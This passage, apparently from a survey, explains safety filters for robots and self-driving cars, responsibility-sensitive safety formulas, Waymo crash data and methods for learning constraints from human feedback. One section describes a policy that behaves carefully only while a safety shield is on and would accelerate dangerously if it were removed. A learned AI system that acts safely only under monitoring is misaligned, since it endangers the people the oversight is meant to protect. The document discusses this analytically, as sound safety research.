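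Nakamura and colleagues also tested whether the filter could stop a real robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles. They deliberately trained a poor policy by showing it how to lift bags by the closed end, with the opening sealed on the inside so that nothing fell out. With unsealed bags, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 of 15, and in three of those only one sweet fell out. A good policy spilled one sweet in 15 attempts both with and without the filter. The test was small, but it suggests that the filter can prevent many spills without hindering a policy that rarely spills.

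Such a filter needs examples of the harm it is meant to prevent. In 150 of Nakamura and colleagues' 1,300 recordings, someone spilled the sweets on purpose. The filter worked with bags of Skittles in new colours, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which were stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the network recognised the new bags as similar but couldn't predict how they would move.

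A world model can also make an unfamiliar danger look safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering a certain forbidden area. The world model predicted that if the car drove in, it would jump to a safe place outside. The paper's filter, UNISafe, trains several networks to make the same prediction and treats strong disagreement between them as a failure that it must prevent.

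This works only if the networks disagree when they are wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested a simulated car that went 1.5 times as fast as usual in a slippery area. The networks had all learned from recordings without the slippery area, so they all made the same wrong prediction, and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares each prediction with what the cameras show next. When recent errors are large, it considers a range of possible outcomes around the prediction and plans for the worst of them. In the same test, it steered the car away in time.

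The paper also tested four filters on a real arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Over 480 runs, each filter monitored recordings of good and bad throws. When the world model received delayed images, the paper's own filter rescued twice as many of the bad throws as the next best filter. It took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the others, but was still fast enough for a robot acting 15 times a second.

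### What a guarantee assumes

The following-gap filter works perfectly on paper, but small errors can defeat it.

Its measurements have to be right. If the sensors report a gap of 35 metres when the real gap is 30, the filter calculates a limit of +1.07 m/s² and lets the policy accelerate at +1. The required response was to brake. (A later section covers accidents in which automated cars misread the scene.)

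The filter's model of the car also has to be accurate. The calculation assumes that the brakes respond at once. If the car continues to accelerate at 1 m/s² for half a second after the filter intervenes, it uses up about 1.8 of its 2 metres of margin. A developer can allow for this delay only if someone has measured it.

Two safety requirements can conflict even if the car has strong brakes. Suppose the gap in front requires braking at 0.71 m/s² or more, while a truck close behind makes braking harder than 0.5 m/s² dangerous. No acceleration satisfies both limits, so the developer has to decide beforehand which one the car may violate, for example with a priority order like the one Censi and colleagues use.

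Guarantees for learned filters are much weaker. Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfect solution would assure safety only to the extent that the training data for the world model and the classifier represent it. They also say that their practical version has no formal assurance. Seo and colleagues provide a statistical guarantee, but it covers only how often the filter mistakes familiar situations for unfamiliar ones.

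Cao and Bansal's guarantee covers prediction errors, not accidents. With the settings they used for the tomato, there is at least a 75% chance that the error exceeds the filter's allowance in no more than 45% of time steps, plus a correction that shrinks as the run gets longer. The guarantee assumes that the run resembles the ones used for calibration, which may not be true once the filter starts changing what the robot does. The filter did well in tests, which is separate evidence, but Cao and Bansal say their method provides no formal guarantee of safety.

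### Excessive caution and deadlock

A filter can prevent every accident by never letting the robot move. Researchers therefore count unfinished attempts as well as failures. Seo and colleagues counted both in 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block from a stack of three. They compared UNISafe with Nakamura and colleagues' filter and with a version of UNISafe that also counted ordinary randomness as uncertainty.

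| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Nakamura and colleagues' filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe counting randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe gave the best balance, but it replaced more than a third of the policy's actions. Counting ordinary randomness as uncertainty prevented only a few more failures and made the robot less successful than it was without a filter.

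The threshold can matter just as much. In the earlier test with three blocks, Nakamura and colleagues also tried a filter that blocked actions when the estimated risk of breaking the constraint was too high. Lowering the maximum allowed risk from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced failures from 28% to 22% but raised unfinished attempts from 4% to 70%.

A filter can also be cautious because of gaps in the training data. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on a car that only went straight or turned left, the filter treated a position as unsafe if the car would have to turn right to escape.

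A robot can get stuck even when its filter is working correctly. If the policy keeps commanding the robot to move straight through an obstacle, the safe action closest to that command may be to stay still. At the next step the policy repeats the command, and the filter stops the robot again. The filter checks only whether the next action is safe, so the policy has to find a way around the obstacle.

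Cao and Bansal saw UNISafe stall in this way when they made the world model less accurate in a simulated task. The robot had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it repeatedly classified the situation as unfamiliar and took control, and the robot often made no progress. They couldn't have seen this problem in their tomato tests, because the robot was replaying recorded movements instead of reacting to the filter.

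One argument for stopping a robot mid-task is that an unfinished attempt is better than a failure, since a broken vase stays broken while a stalled robot can try again. This is reasonable for a robot arm at a table, but a car that stalls on a motorway may be in serious danger.

### Training with the filter on or off

A developer can train the policy with the filter already running or add the filter afterwards. AEGIS shows that a filter added afterwards can take the robot into situations the policy never learned to handle. Cao and Bansal similarly attribute unfinished attempts with their own filter to the policy not having been trained to resume its task after an intervention. Kalweit and colleagues' simulated car had the same kind of problem, never leaving its starting lane when the rules were added only after training.

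Keeping the filter on during training prevents accidents and lets the policy learn to work within the filter's limits. But the policy may come to depend on the filter. Suppose the following-gap filter replaces an acceleration of +1 with −0.71, and training then gives the policy the reward for the gentle braking. The policy learns to select +1 in this situation. The car appears to drive carefully while the filter is running, but it would accelerate towards the car in front if someone switched the filter off.

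Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to train a policy when a shield corrects its unsafe actions. The first gives an unsafe action the same reward as the safe action that replaced it, so the policy never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions. The second penalises the policy whenever the shield corrects it, which discourages unsafe actions, but the final policy may still include them. They conclude that in both cases the shield has to stay on after training.

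The penalty can also make the policy less effective. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' tests, a robot had to visit two places on a grid while avoiding walls and another moving robot. It found the best route only when the policy ranked three actions for the shield to choose from and received no penalty for the unsafe ones. With penalties, it took a worse route. The experiments compare learning with and without a shield but don't measure how often a policy trained with a shield would cause harm if the shield failed.

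## How does responsibility-sensitive safety divide what a car may choose from what it must do?

Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) is a set of formulas that define the distances a car must keep and how it must respond when a distance becomes too short. While the distances are safe, the car may choose how to drive. Three researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, published RSS in 2017. The year before, they had published a design in which a car learned what to aim for, but the limit on how close it could get to other cars was not learned.

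### Learned desires and fixed limits

In the 2016 design, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues split the driving policy in two because they concluded that a car can't practically learn to avoid very rare crashes from rewards alone. The learned part chooses what they call desires, which are a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a label for each nearby car (give way to it, go ahead of it, or keep clear of it).

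The other part is a planning program that involves no learning. It turns the desires into a path for the next second, with ten positions a tenth of a second apart. Paths score lower for departing from the desires. If the label for another car is "give way", for example, a path scores lower unless it reaches the place where the two cars' paths cross at least half a second after the other car does. The program picks the highest-scoring path that meets some hard limits. The path must stay on the road, and it must not come close to where another car is likely to be at about the same time.

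With this split, a mistake in the learned part should make the ride less comfortable or slower, but not less safe. If the learned part chooses to move into a gap that is too small, every path into the gap breaks a limit, so the program picks a path that stays out of it.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried the design on a double merge, where two streams of traffic meet and some cars in each must cross to the other side. Drivers have to negotiate for space, which is hard to capture in written rules. The learned part first imitated human drivers and then improved through ten rounds of self-play in a simulator. The researchers call this a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment because it relied on proprietary software and data. They report no collision rates.

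The hard limits also depended on predictions. A path could stay well clear of where the car ahead was likely to be and still end in a crash if that car braked unexpectedly. RSS instead requires a car to be ready for the worst that other drivers might reasonably do.

### Five rules of careful driving

No car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't escape if they close in on it. They aim instead for a car that never causes an accident and can make up for reasonable mistakes by others. Their model is the duty of care, a legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They break it down into five rules:

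1. Don't run into the car ahead.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Wait for others to give you right of way, even if it is yours.
4. Take care where you can't see well.
5. Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

Most of the paper turns these rules into formulas. The formulas have to match how people understand the duty of care, and an engineer must be able to prove that a car follows them. They also have to allow normal driving. A car that changed lanes only when nobody else had to adjust would block traffic, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that reading of "careful".

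### How long the gap must be

For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

d_min = max(0, v_r ρ + ½ a_max ρ² + (v_r + a_max ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max))

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate by up to a_max during that time and must then brake at a rate of at least b_min. The hardest braking it has to expect from the front car is b_max. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last gives the distance the front car needs.

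Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and the response time is 0.5 seconds. The rear car may accelerate at 3 m/s² and will then brake at 4 m/s², while the front car may brake at 8 m/s².

- During the response time, the rear car covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² = 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 m/s.
- Braking to a stop takes it another 21.5² / 8 = 57.8 metres.
- The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres.

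The gap must therefore be 10.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 metres, or about 2.2 seconds. If the rear car can reliably brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the required gap falls to 23.9 metres, or 1.2 seconds.

If the rear car doesn't accelerate and both cars brake equally hard, the formula reduces to the minimum gap, speed times response time, which is 10 metres here. The possible acceleration adds 8.2 metres and the difference in braking adds 25. The difference in braking also means that the required gap in seconds grows with speed. With the original figures, the required gap at 30 m/s is 83 metres, or 2.8 seconds.

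Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the rear car's braking figure as the hardest braking that is still comfortable. A car that brakes gently needs a longer gap than one that is allowed to jolt its passengers, and passengers could reasonably have a say in that choice. But the car must be able to brake as hard as the formula assumes. If it follows 23.9 metres behind, assuming it can brake at 6 m/s², but worn tyres allow only 4 m/s², in the worst case it will hit the stopped front car at about 12 m/s (45 km/h).

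### The response the car owes

When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must make a "proper response". During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate harder than a_max. After that, it must brake at b_min or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it must not set off until the gap is safe. The front car must not brake harder than b_max.

A similar formula gives the safe distance between cars side by side. A situation is dangerous only if the distances along and across the road are both too short, and the proper response depends on which became too short last. If two cars are side by side and one drifts too close to the other, the drifting car must stop moving sideways. If one car comes too close behind another, the rear car must brake.

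These rules also cover the van that cuts in 0.8 seconds ahead. The van is at fault because it moved across when the distance along the road was already too short. The fifth rule still requires the car behind to brake or steer out of danger if it can do so without breaking the rules towards anyone else.

Each car works out its proper response to every other car separately, then obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration. This works only if the limits never conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a rule that a car should speed up slightly when another approaches fast from behind. A car might then have to speed up for the car behind and brake for the car ahead at the same time. RSS has no such rule, because it makes the rear car responsible for the gap. The car in front must therefore brake just as hard when a truck is following too closely, even though the truck may hit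 it.

### Why following the rules prevents a crash

The proof that a car following these rules never hits the car in front uses induction. It shows that if the car is safe at one stage, it will be safe at the next.

The car may set off only when the gap is safe. The cars can't touch unless the gap first shrinks to the minimum. At that moment, the rear car by definition still has just enough room to stop, even if it accelerates throughout its response time and the front car brakes at b_max. The proper response therefore ends with either a safe gap or a stationary, undamaged car that won't set off until the gap is safe. Either way, the same reasoning covers the next stretch of driving.

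According to Hasuo, a crucial feature of RSS is that it reduces future safety to a condition the car can check now. The car needs only the current gap and speeds, so it doesn't have to predict the rest of the trip.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the approach to junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users. Even with a green light, for instance, a car must brake for another car stuck in the junction if it has room to stop. They prove that if every road user followed the rules, there would be no collisions.

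### Who chooses the numbers

The proof works for a wide range of parameter values, but the gap it requires varies greatly. The table shows how the gap changes under different assumptions from those in the example, with both cars still travelling at 20 m/s.

| Change to the example | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 43.2 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 23.9 m |
| Response time 0.3 s, acceleration 2 m/s² | 34.1 m |
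| Response time 0.7 s | 50.8 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 48.2 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 68.2 m |

(The values in the third row come from an example that Hasuo cites.)

If the front car brakes at 9 m/s² when the formula allows for only 8, the proof no longer applies and the cars may collide. Assuming a higher braking limit covers more cars but requires longer gaps. At the extreme, a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and traffic couldn't flow normally.

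Physics determines the form of the rule, but society has to choose how strict it is. No calculation can settle how much road space people should give up to guard against unusually hard braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this and argue that regulators should set the parameters, because the parameters determine what drivers may assume about one another. The values could differ between human drivers and self-driving cars, and between dry, wet and icy roads.

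### An obligation and a permission

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translated part of RSS into deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. The ordinary logic of necessity doesn't suit driving rules, because whatever is necessary must happen, whereas a car can fail to meet an obligation not to crash.

One reading of responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) is that it forbids a car to drive aggressively but permits it to drive assertively. A car that needs to change lanes, for example, may start to do so without waiting for another driver to make room. It may also choose to wait, because RSS doesn't require assertive driving. Preference learning is therefore a good way to decide how assertive a car should be within these limits.

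The translation showed that the rule about right of way was incomplete. Drivers can all obey it without ever giving way, but then everyone waits at the junction forever. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore added an obligation for the drivers, as a group, to let someone go. They left out the rules on poor visibility and avoidable accidents because they considered them too vague to formalize, although the 2017 paper defines both.

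Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also object that RSS covers only collisions between a car and its neighbours. A car that keeps braking for no reason may make the driver behind brake too, so that a third car runs into the second. Under RSS, the first car is not at fault as long as it never brakes too hard, so they conclude that RSS allows a car to help cause accidents between other cars.

Under RSS, the third driver should have kept a safe distance, but that is little help on roads where many people follow too closely. The formal version of the fifth rule covers only dangers between the car itself and another road user, so it doesn't apply here, though the informal wording suggests it might. A developer could make needless braking rarer, without forbidding it, by penalising it in the learned part of the policy.

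### Computer-checked proofs and current uses

The 2017 proofs were written by hand, and Hasuo warned that such proofs could contain human errors, especially for complex traffic. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) verified the rules for movement along a lane with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. Their model allows any acceleration within the car's limits while the gap is safe, so the proof covers many styles of driving. The proof applies only while the car's behaviour matches the model, so they also generate monitors that check for this.

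Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, proved the safety of a simplex architecture in which RSS determines when the simple controller takes over from the complex one. They applied it to a car that has to pull over. One fallback brings the car to its stopping place without a collision, as long as other cars hold their speed. If they don't, a second fallback drops the goal of reaching the stopping place and only avoids collisions.

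Mobileye's researchers designed RSS as part of a complete driving system. Their 2017 paper describes a planner that seeks a comfortable, efficient drive within the safety limits. In 2018 they applied the rules to a US government list of typical pre-crash situations. Hasuo describes several other uses, such as deciding who is liable for a crash and scoring a drive by how much it exceeded the required distances. A software library lets developers apply some of the rules in simulators. Supporters have promoted RSS in work on the industry standard IEEE 2846, which a later section covers.

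Researchers still build on RSS. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies it to cars that hand some driving functions to outside computers. If communicating with those computers raised the response time in the earlier example from 0.5 to 0.7 seconds, the car would need another 7.6 metres. *ScenePilot* (2026) uses a modified version of RSS to create difficult tests for driving software, looking for situations in which the software fails to avoid a physically avoidable crash.

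### Missed cars, blame and blocked traffic

RSS can't protect a car from something it hasn't detected. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that if the sensors miss the vehicle ahead, nothing guarantees that the car will obey even the first rule.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that RSS is a model of safe decisions, and that developers can test sensing separately on recorded data. They propose detecting each object with at least two independent systems. If each system has a one-in-30,000 chance of a dangerous miss in any hour, and the misses are independent, both systems fail together about once in a billion hours. But if one miss in a hundred has a cause that affects both, such as thick fog, this happens about once in three million hours. The argument therefore depends heavily on independence, which is hard to prove for rare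 conditions.

RSS can also excuse a crash instead of preventing it. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing on a red light while a car approaches on green. Under RSS, the car may keep its normal speed and assume that she will stay there. If she steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car isn't responsible. The car may also assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle won't jump into the road.

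Sometimes nobody in a crash is to blame. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, and the car in front swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The follower may have no room to stop or swerve. Under RSS, the follower isn't responsible for hitting the stationary vehicle, because it was entitled to assume that the car in front was keeping its own safe distance. The driver who swerved broke the rules by not keeping that distance, but wasn't in the collision.

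Any usable rule has to leave some risks uncovered. A car that prepared for every pedestrian to step out would have to drive very slowly past every pavement, and human drivers assume that most pedestrians won't step out. The fifth rule also requires a car to avoid crashes caused by other people's mistakes when it can. But manufacturers benefit from clear limits on responsibility because, as Hasuo notes, their liability is otherwise unpredictable, and that is a good reason for someone else to decide which assumptions are reasonable. A regulator could, for example, require cars to allow for children running out near a school.

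The opposite complaint is that RSS makes cars too cautious. If cars are 5 metres long and travel at 20 m/s, a gap of 43.2 metres allows about 1,500 cars an hour in each lane, while 23.9 metres allows about 2,500. Other drivers may also move into a long gap, which forces the car to drop back again. *ScenePilot* describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative, which it says is desirable for guaranteeing safety on the road but unhelpful for finding the limits of what a car can survive.

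Developers can relax the rules and still keep the proof. A car with strong brakes and a fast computer needs less following distance. Hasuo also describes an extension that lets the car swerve as well as brake, which allows shorter gaps when there is free space alongside. But each relaxation adds an assumption that must hold when the car in front brakes.

### A proof or a driving record?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that it would take far too long to judge a car by its record on the road instead of by a proof, as many supporters of learned driving would do. They estimate that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours, or per 30 million miles at 30 mph. They think society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer, which would take some 30 billion miles to show. Even that distance isn't quite enough, because a car that averaged one fatal accident per 30 billion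 miles would have more than a one-in-three chance of covering it without one. Any change to the planning software would also mean driving those miles again.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that a simulator can prove that a car is safe, even if it can supply enough miles of test driving. A simulator that accurately predicts one driving policy's accident rate could still be wrong about a new policy, which might confuse human drivers in a way nobody has modelled.

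There is still a strong case for judging safety by driving records. Showing a thousandfold improvement takes thirty billion miles, but people might reasonably accept a car that is five or ten times safer than a human driver, which would take fewer miles to show. A record also covers everything that the RSS proof assumes, including how the sensors, the brakes and other road users behave. And injuries are much more common than deaths, so a large fleet can measure injury rates in far fewer miles.

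The largest published comparison comes from Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas, giving more weight to the places where its cars drive most.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
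|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo's cars had about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers over the same distance. They also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Chance can't plausibly explain differences this large. The company produced the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require, published the underlying data, and followed methods from peer-reviewed papers.

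The improvement was smallest for rear-end crashes. Waymo had 88 such crashes with injuries, against 169 expected, a reduction of 48%. At junctions the reduction was 96%. RSS would normally hold the rear driver responsible for a rear-end crash, but Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. It doesn't publish who was to blame, so its figures don't show how many of the 88 were other drivers running into its cars.

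The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has too few motorway miles to include, and only cities with little snow. Analysts also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so they don't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver.

The record provides little evidence about deaths. Waymo counts them with serious injuries but says it hasn't driven far enough to assess them separately. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have one fatal crash per 30 million miles. At that rate, they would have about nine over Waymo's distance, which should be enough for a rough comparison, so the human rate on these streets is probably lower. At one per 100 million miles, they would have fewer than three, and a car no safer than a human driver would have about a 7%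 chance of having none.

Waymo's simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, offer indirect evidence. Its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This shows that the system can avoid many fatal mistakes that people make. Reconstructions of human crashes can't reveal new kinds of fatal mistake that only an automated car would make, and a thousandfold improvement still can't be measured directly. Quartz reports that the fleet had driven more than 220 million miles through March, so it added about 50 million in the next three months. At that pace, driving 30 billion miles would take about 150 years, although a growing fleet would need less time.

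Waymo's results also combine many versions of its software, as do studies of features such as automatic emergency braking. A good record across many versions is evidence that the company's development process works, but it doesn't prove that the next version is safe. Waymo relies on a separate safety assessment before each release, then uses the crash record to check that assessment.

The record also doesn't show that learning is safer than fixed limits. It covers the whole service, including sensors, maps and remote assistance, and doesn't separate the effect of learned driving from the effect of any fixed rules. But a fleet's recordings could help test the assumptions behind RSS. Braking harder than 8 m/s² is much more common than fatal crashes, so a developer could measure how often drivers do it without waiting for billions of miles of driving.

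## Can the constraints themselves be learned from people?

Responsibility-sensitive safety can require a car to keep a minimum gap because engineers can measure speeds, response times and braking rates. Nobody has a comparable formula for handing someone a knife. A robot shouldn't hold it out blade first, but that rule doesn't cover where the blade should point while the robot crosses the room. Keeping a set distance from people is no simpler, since a robot at a distance that suits one child may frighten another. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues) gives the example of a hot cup of coffee, which a robot should not hand to a child. Any adult knows this, but a developer could not list every hot object and every person who might drop one.

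Developers can try to get such limits from people by inferring them from what people do, asking people to judge a machine's behaviour, or writing rules in ordinary language.

### Inferring limits from what people avoid

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers constraints from demonstrations. It usually assumes that the developer already knows the reward, such as points for finishing quickly. If a skilled person keeps giving up some of that reward, they may be obeying a constraint.

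A typical method starts with no constraints and trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible. It then compares the policy's trajectories with a person's. In a kitchen, the policy might carry a knife straight past people with the blade forward, while the person always turns the blade away. The method raises the penalty for pointing a blade at someone, trains a new policy, and compares again. It stops when the policy behaves much like the person. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) point out in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* that training a new policy in every round takes a lot of computation.

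Demonstrations are also ambiguous. A driver who stays three seconds behind another car may be obeying a limit or may be in no hurry. The most informative drivers are those who would gain from moving closer but don't. And the method learns what people do, which may not be safe. The motorway-ramp drives described earlier include frequent short gaps, so a limit inferred from them could be below the minimum safe gap.

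*Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lindner, 2023), a doctoral thesis at ETH Zurich, drops the assumption that the reward is known. Its method relies on the fact that if two people each keep their average cost within a limit, any mixture of their behaviour does too. Suppose one driver averages two seconds of close following per trip and never brakes hard, while another never follows closely but averages four hard brakings. If both are within the limit and the cost is a weighted sum of the two habits, a policy that averages one second of close following and two hard brakings is also within it. The method allows any mixture of the demonstrated behaviour and nothing else. This makes it cautious as long as the demonstrators were safe, but it also forbids safe behaviour that is not such a mixture.

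### Asking people to judge

Judging a trajectory usually takes less skill than demonstrating one. But comparisons alone can't produce a limit, because they determine only the differences between scores. Safe RLHF, which Dai, Pan and colleagues published in 2024 for language models, solves this by having raters mark each response as safe or unsafe, as well as say which of two responses is more helpful and which is more harmful. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model, while the harmfulness comparisons and safety labels train a cost model. The Lagrangian method then uses both models to train the language model.

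The safe and unsafe labels give the cost a zero point. Training treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory that sits exactly on the limit and has a cost of zero:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^C)

where C is the trajectory's estimated cost. A cost of −2 means an 88% chance that a rater would call the trajectory safe, and a cost of 2 means a 12% chance. Adding 10 to every cost would now make nearly everything look unsafe, so the labels would contradict it.

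Learning constraints from people is harder for robots than for chatbots, because a chatbot's response gets one judgment, whereas a robot's task consists of many actions and the errors in judging them add up. If a cost model, which scores how unsafe each action is, is 0.01 too low at each step, its total is 10 too low after 1,000 steps. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, avoid this problem by not building a reward or cost model. People compare stretches of recorded behaviour by how well the robot does its task, which provides the objective, and separately label each stretch safe or unsafe, which provides the constraint. Training raises the probability of the safe stretches and lowers that of the unsafe ones, much as direct preference optimisation does with preferred and rejected trajectories.

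Gong and colleagues report that, in tests with synthetic and real human feedback, their method outperformed earlier ones, including some that had access to the true rewards and costs. But the limit exists only inside the policy, so developers have no separate cost function to inspect or build into a safety filter.

In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Reddy, Varakantham and Paruchuri learn a cost from safety labels alone. An evaluator calls a stretch safe only if every moment in it is safe. Each moment in a safe stretch then gets the label 0, and each moment in an unsafe stretch gets the label 1. Many of these labels are wrong, but the errors tend to cancel out. A harmless two-second gap gets both labels because it appears in some safe stretches and some unsafe ones, while a 0.3-second gap always gets a 1.

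The method fails when a safe moment nearly always comes just before a dangerous one, because the safe moment then rarely gets a 0. The developer can avoid this by labelling every moment separately, but that is far more work. Reddy and colleagues needed such labels for their more complex tasks, including a driving task. To save effort, they asked only about trajectories that contained enough unfamiliar situations. Their feedback came from a program, and they expect feedback from real people to be noisier.

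None of these labels distinguishes brushing against a branch from hitting a pedestrian. In a small example from Papadimitriou and Brown, a robot can take a good route, a bad route, or a slightly worse one. The usual Bradley–Terry comparisons rank the three routes but don't show that the gap between the good route and the bad one is much larger than the gap between the bad one and the worst.

Their remedy is to have a person sort demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and say roughly how far apart the groups are. Sorting 30 demonstrations into three groups of ten gives 300 comparisons without anyone making each one. The formula then subtracts a margin from the preferred trajectory's score, so the scores must be further apart to fit the person's choice.

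The algorithm searches for the constraints that best explain these rankings. At each step it picks one feature, such as contact with a person, and either changes whether that feature counts as a constraint or adjusts its penalty. It keeps changes that make the rankings more probable and occasionally keeps one that doesn't, so that it explores other explanations. It doesn't need to train a new policy during the search. Papadimitriou and Brown report that it recovers constraints of differing severity more accurately than earlier methods. But it learns a penalty for each violation, which the developer would have to turn into a limit separately.

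### Rare, severe harm

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) shows why a cost model can be dangerous even if it gets every comparison and label right. Whether a policy meets a limit on average cost depends on how bad the worst trips are, but Bradley–Terry training mainly teaches the model to rank trips in the right order.

Suppose the limit is an average of 20 units of harm per trip. Four trips in five cause 10 units each. On the fifth, the robot hits something, ends up in an awkward position and hits more things, causing 100 units in total. The average is 28, so the policy breaks the limit. Suppose also that the cost model gives each mild trip a cost of −1 and the severe one a cost of 1. It ranks all the trips correctly and puts each on the right side of zero. But the average cost is −0.6, which counts as within the limit, so training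 does not correct the policy.

True costs often have this lopsided shape because one accident leads to others, while the Bradley–Terry model tends to produce a symmetrical spread. Li, Ruan and Geng correct for this with a "dead zone" of width δ above the limit. For trips that people label unsafe, they change the formula to

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(C − δ))

With no dead zone, a cost of 1 gives a 73% chance that the trip is unsafe. With δ at 4, the same cost gives only 5%, so training keeps raising the cost, which must reach 5 to give 73% again. The average cost in the example then becomes 0.2, which is over the limit, so training starts to make the policy safer.

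The method includes two other changes. It rewards the cost model for spreading out its estimates, because a policy learns little when every trip seems about equally harmful. It also trains the cost model first on stored judgments, then corrects it with small batches of new ones as the policy changes. At the same time, the method adjusts δ until the share of trips with a cost above zero matches the share that people label unsafe.

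The main tests used simulated robots that had to reach a target, push an object or press a button without hitting obstacles. The table compares the method with an adaptation of Safe RLHF, the method of Reddy and colleagues, and a method that knew the true costs.

| Task and cost limit | True costs known | Safe RLHF | Reddy and colleagues | Dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target, 20 | reward 23.5, cost 20.7 | reward 24.3, cost 27.0 | reward 5.8, cost 8.2 | reward 23.4, cost 18.5 |
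| Push an object, 35 | reward 4.8, cost 36.2 | reward 4.1, cost 41.9 | reward 1.1, cost 20.1 | reward 3.2, cost 34.9 |
| Press a button, 40 | reward 9.0, cost 38.3 | reward 9.0, cost 50.8 | reward −2.0, cost 4.3 | reward 8.7, cost 37.5 |

Safe RLHF exceeded the true limit by 20% to 35%, although its policies met the limit they had learned. Reddy and colleagues' method was so cautious that the robots achieved little. Only the dead zone kept the average cost within the limit on all three tasks while earning a good share of the reward, though it gave up a third of the reward on the pushing task. In two simulated motorway tasks with a limit of 0.1, the dead zone had costs of 0.07 and 0.08, while Safe RLHF again exceeded the limit.

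The advantage was smaller on three tasks where the robots only had to stay below a speed limit. On one of them, Safe RLHF stayed within the limit and earned about 6% more reward. This fits the explanation, since going slightly too fast may not lead to a series of further violations.

A simpler fix would be to train Safe RLHF against a stricter limit. Li, Ruan and Geng tried this, and it reduced harm, but with a worse balance between harm and reward. With real people, the limit also exists only in their labels, so there is no number to lower.

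The dead zone has to be about the right size. A width of 1 worked best, while 0.1 barely helped and 2 made the robots too cautious. Li, Ruan and Geng could tell which width worked best because the simulator reported the true costs. The automatic adjustment is a less reliable way to set the width, because it checks how many trips are unsafe but not how unsafe they are. In the example above, the faulty cost model correctly puts one trip in five over the limit, so the adjustment would change nothing. Li, Ruan and Geng prove that the dead zone raises the estimated cost of unsafe trips, but not that the estimate reaches the right level. The method also assumes that people's judgments contain no errors or inconsistencies.

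### Safety that a crowd agrees on

Li, Ruan and Geng rely on people to say which trips are unsafe. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to infer what is safe from ordinary comparisons by people who want different things. One person may want a robot to go left and another right, but neither wants it to enter a dangerous area.

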